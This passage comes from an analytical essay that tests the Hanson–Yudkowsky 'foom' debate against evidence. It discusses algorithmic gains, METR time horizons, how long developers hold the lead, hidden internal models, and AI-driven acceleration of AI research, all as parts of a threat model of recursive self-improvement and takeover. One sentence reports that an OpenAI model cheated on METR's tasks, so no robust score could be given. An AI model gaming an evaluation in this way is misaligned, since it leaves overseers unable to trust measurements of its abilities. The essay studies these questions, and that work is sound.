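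The other change that mattered more at larger scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The revised version of the paper reconstructs the total gain by 2023 as follows, with shares calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply.

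| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. This is much lumpier than Hanson's picture of progress by many small steps, but the total is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than ten thousand times the compute of any of the runs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at the low end of the experiments, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times, though the two changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The figure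 of 77 times for 2017 is more reliable, because it needs less extrapolation and earlier studies found similar gains of 60 times and 20 to 50 times.

The evidence is also incomplete on Hanson's distinction between architecture and content, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, the closest thing in a language model to what he calls content. They cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, and one newer dataset was claimed to be 10 times better. Their accounts stop in 2023, before models that reason at length before answering became common. Hanson could add that the Transformer itself combined earlier ideas, including attention and the residual connections that AlphaGo Zero used.

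Even so, a factor of 77 is well within the range that Hanson said would matter. Whether it meets his criterion depends on the measure, because he spoke of performance and this is a saving in compute. By the fitted curves, a Transformer with a 2023 compute budget has about 40% less removable error than an LSTM with the same budget. That gain is a factor of hundreds in compute but less than a factor of 2 in error. Neither figure measures how much a given drop in error adds to useful ability.

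### A large idea that many developers shared

On my reading, the Transformer was a big lump, but it did not put one team far ahead of the world, mainly because Google's researchers published it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design the following year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, if Google had kept the design secret and nobody else had found it, rivals using LSTMs would have needed about three years to make up a factor of 77. That is a long lead for a company, but far less than foom requires.

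Because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, its effect was also spread over time. It was a modest improvement at the scale of the smallest experiments, and part of its value appeared only as compute budgets rose. This is only a partial explanation, since most of the advantage, on a logarithmic scale, was already present at 2017 budgets. But it does mean that smooth progress is weak evidence that the ideas behind it were small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers, with no new ideas after the first, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

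Yudkowsky's small team in a basement would do badly in such a world, because an idea of this type is worth least to those with little compute. Large developers gain more from the same published idea. They may also be the first to recognize the next one, since a method that looks unremarkable in a small experiment can turn out to be far better in a large one.

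## Whether AI ability has jumped and whether one developer has pulled ahead

Foom combines a sudden jump in ability, a large lead for one developer, and self-improvement that makes the lead grow. These can happen separately. All the big developers might jump together, one might pull ahead slowly by spending more, or AI might speed up research in every laboratory at once. A year of fast AI progress is therefore weak evidence for foom until we know which developers made the gains.

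### Jumps in ability

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018, last updated in May 2020) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that lifts some measure of performance well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps, and it knew of no compelling reason to expect one near human-level AI.

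In his 2019 interview, Hanson recalled an analysis of AlphaGo, which may look like an exception. In that analysis, AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date but on trend for the amount of compute it used. If that is right, DeepMind got there early mainly because it used more compute, which a rich rival could also have bought.

One of the longest records of general-purpose models' ability is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to the website Globaia, the horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April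 2026, or roughly 15 doublings.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent time horizons and puts their doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. The last two columns below use that rate to compare each new record with the time since the previous one.

| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Gain over previous record, in months of trend | Months since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | – | – |
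| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 | 1.1 | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 | 4.3 | about 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 | 2.3 | about 2 |

The largest departure from the trend was Opus 4.6, which put the record about two months ahead. The confidence intervals are so wide that even this may be noise. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. It could give no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

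In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of work they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Extending the older trend from April would give about 55 hours, so a working week is not a jump above that trend.

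The research institute Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first reasoning model appeared that September, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This change in the rate of progress doesn't count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition.

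The index has climbed even faster in recent months. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a record one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which ProPakistani lists at 160. About five months later, Fable 5.2 scored 13 points higher than Fable 5, a gain that would have taken eleven months at the earlier rate of 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests. But even if a single release had produced all 13 points, the jump would have equaled less than a year of earlier progress.

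These jumps look small partly because they are measured in years of progress. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about seven in one year and would grow by a factor of several hundred million in ten, so a ten-year jump is far too strict a test for AI today. A one-year jump would take a model from doing a week's work to doing about seven weeks' work, which could matter a great deal if only one developer had such a model.

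### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year and that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The jumps from one leader to the next have also become smaller.

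A long stay at the top isn't the same as a large lead, since a model could stay narrowly ahead for a year if nobody released anything better. The one-point gap of June 2026 was worth less than a month at the usual pace. In November the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

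Reasoning models were a big idea that sped up the whole field, but the idea spread quickly, and OpenAI kept first place for only about half a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score among them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, cites Epoch AI data showing that models running on consumer hardware match the abilities of the best models within about 12 months. Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so they are probably less than 12 months behind.

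All these comparisons depend on what companies choose to reveal. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the participating companies' most capable internal models. According to Metavert's summary, METR judged that these models probably had time horizons of 16 hours or more, when the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours. At a doubling time of 129 days, that is a hidden lead of at least 54 days.

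In a similar later case, METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and Anthropic announced the model on November 9. The gap of 47 days is almost exactly the median stay at the top of the public index. The developer in first place may therefore just be the one that released a model most recently, and a rival may have a better model that it has not yet announced.

At present rates, a two-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about 40% longer than its rivals' models can. That is a commercial advantage but far from foom. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, however, the same two months would equal twenty months of progress at present rates. The length of a lead therefore matters less than whether AI is speeding up the leader's research.

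### AI's contribution to AI research

In 2018 AI Impacts doubted that self-improvement would produce anything like a jump. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and for long enough to dominate. It said quantitative models suggesting very fast growth could change its mind, but few measurements existed then to put into such a model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports evidence that AI progress at Anthropic sped up. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It tracked Anthropic's models, released and unreleased, on the company's own version of the Epoch index. By Globaia's summary, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval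 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the trend includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thinks 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the leaders in 2025, because some of its later speed would then have come from catching up. Epoch AI's index gives this reading some support, since no Anthropic model took first place between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and June 2026. But 1.4 would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

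Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public models alone would also fit a constant pace apart from one step up at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out.

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from the fact that a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose that better algorithms used to supply a share *s* of the growth, measured on a log scale, and that compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms must then improve

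1 + 1/*s*

times as fast as they did, which is 2.5 times for *s* = 2/3 and 3 times for *s* = 1/2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' labor, so labor must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times and gets 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

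These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. METR tested a narrower question directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it did not measure the gain over working without AI, which could be much larger.

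Anthropic has also divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task. By its own ratings, the share of this work in which Claude did most of a task before a person approved the result rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People and AI worked together on most of the rest, and no part was fully automatic. Yudkowsky objected to using Engelbart as a test case because Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the work for the feedback to be strong. That objection doesn't apply here, because AI helps with nearly all of the work.

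Strong feedback may still fade. Globaia cites Norman, Landes and Waterman, who point out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-feeding loop does. If the present pace holds, AI will make about two years of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a self-feeding loop would produce four to five years' worth.

It is also unclear how much of the gain has stayed with Anthropic. If Anthropic kept gaining 29 points a year and its rivals 15, its lead would grow each year by about one year of their progress. The public record doesn't show a lead growing like that so far. OpenAI is second on the index, and there is no comparable public study of research inside OpenAI or Google. Some of the benefit spreads, because customers can use Fable 5 for their own research, as METR's participants did. But Anthropic said its redactions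 were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't.

### Hanson's forecast of a century or more

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His reasoning depended heavily on how lumpy progress is. If AI will arrive in one big lump after an average wait of 200 years, he said, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs a great many small steps, it will take 200 years, give or take 10%, and is very unlikely to arrive much sooner.

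In a simple model that makes the inference exact, human-level AI requires *n* equal steps that arrive at random, one after another, and take 200 years in total on average. The standard deviation of the total is then 200/√*n* years. The chance of finishing within ten years is about 5% with one step and below 0.01% with four. With 100 steps, the standard deviation is 20 years, or 10% of the average, which matches Hanson's figure.

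The logic holds, but low lumpiness only narrows the range around the average. The average was calculated from past rates of progress and is accurate only if those rates continue. If the pace instead doubled every ten years, with no lumps, work that would have taken 200 years at the original pace would take only 39.

AI progress seems to have come in mostly small steps, as Hanson expected, but the steps came very quickly. METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days over its whole record, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

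Hanson's standard was higher, since he meant machines that can do nearly all the work people do. Models still fall clearly short of that. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and scoring arguments both depend on judgment, which is harder to train than work a computer can check.

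Even so, a wait of a century now looks very unlikely. Hanson had said that the best guide to how far AI still had to go was the opinion of people with long experience in the field, who in 2019 agreed that it had a long way to go. They no longer agree on this. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, all six forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That date could be years too early and still be much closer than Hanson's estimate.

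### Scoring the old predictions

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn compared predictions from the collected debate with what had happened since, asking whose readers would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which Hanson had thought promising and which modern systems don't need. He also did better in expecting AI before computer emulations of human brains, though both had been very unsure about dates.

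Hanson did better on three questions that bear more directly on foom. He expected AI designs to converge, so that learned content could pass from one system to another. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would store what they had learned about an apple in effectively different languages. Today, people can merge two related image models just by averaging their internal numbers. Hanson also expected improvements in one project to help others. Finally, he gave more weight to compute than Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win.

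The importance of compute supports Hanson's view but also counts against it, because only a few companies can afford enough chips to compete. And Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers may now share less of what they know than they did when 1a3orn wrote.

Yudkowsky says of general models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what he said of AlphaGo, that reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He has a point about design, because a single network that can translate, write and program fits badly with Hanson's picture of many separate tools. Hanson can reply that such a network is useless until it has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in his sense, though nobody coded it by hand. Yudkowsky's verdict is compatible with 1a3orn's, because Yudkowsky is judging how simple a general system can be, while 1a3orn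 is mostly judging how easily advances spread. A simple, general design makes a big jump more plausible, but it is also easier for rivals to copy.
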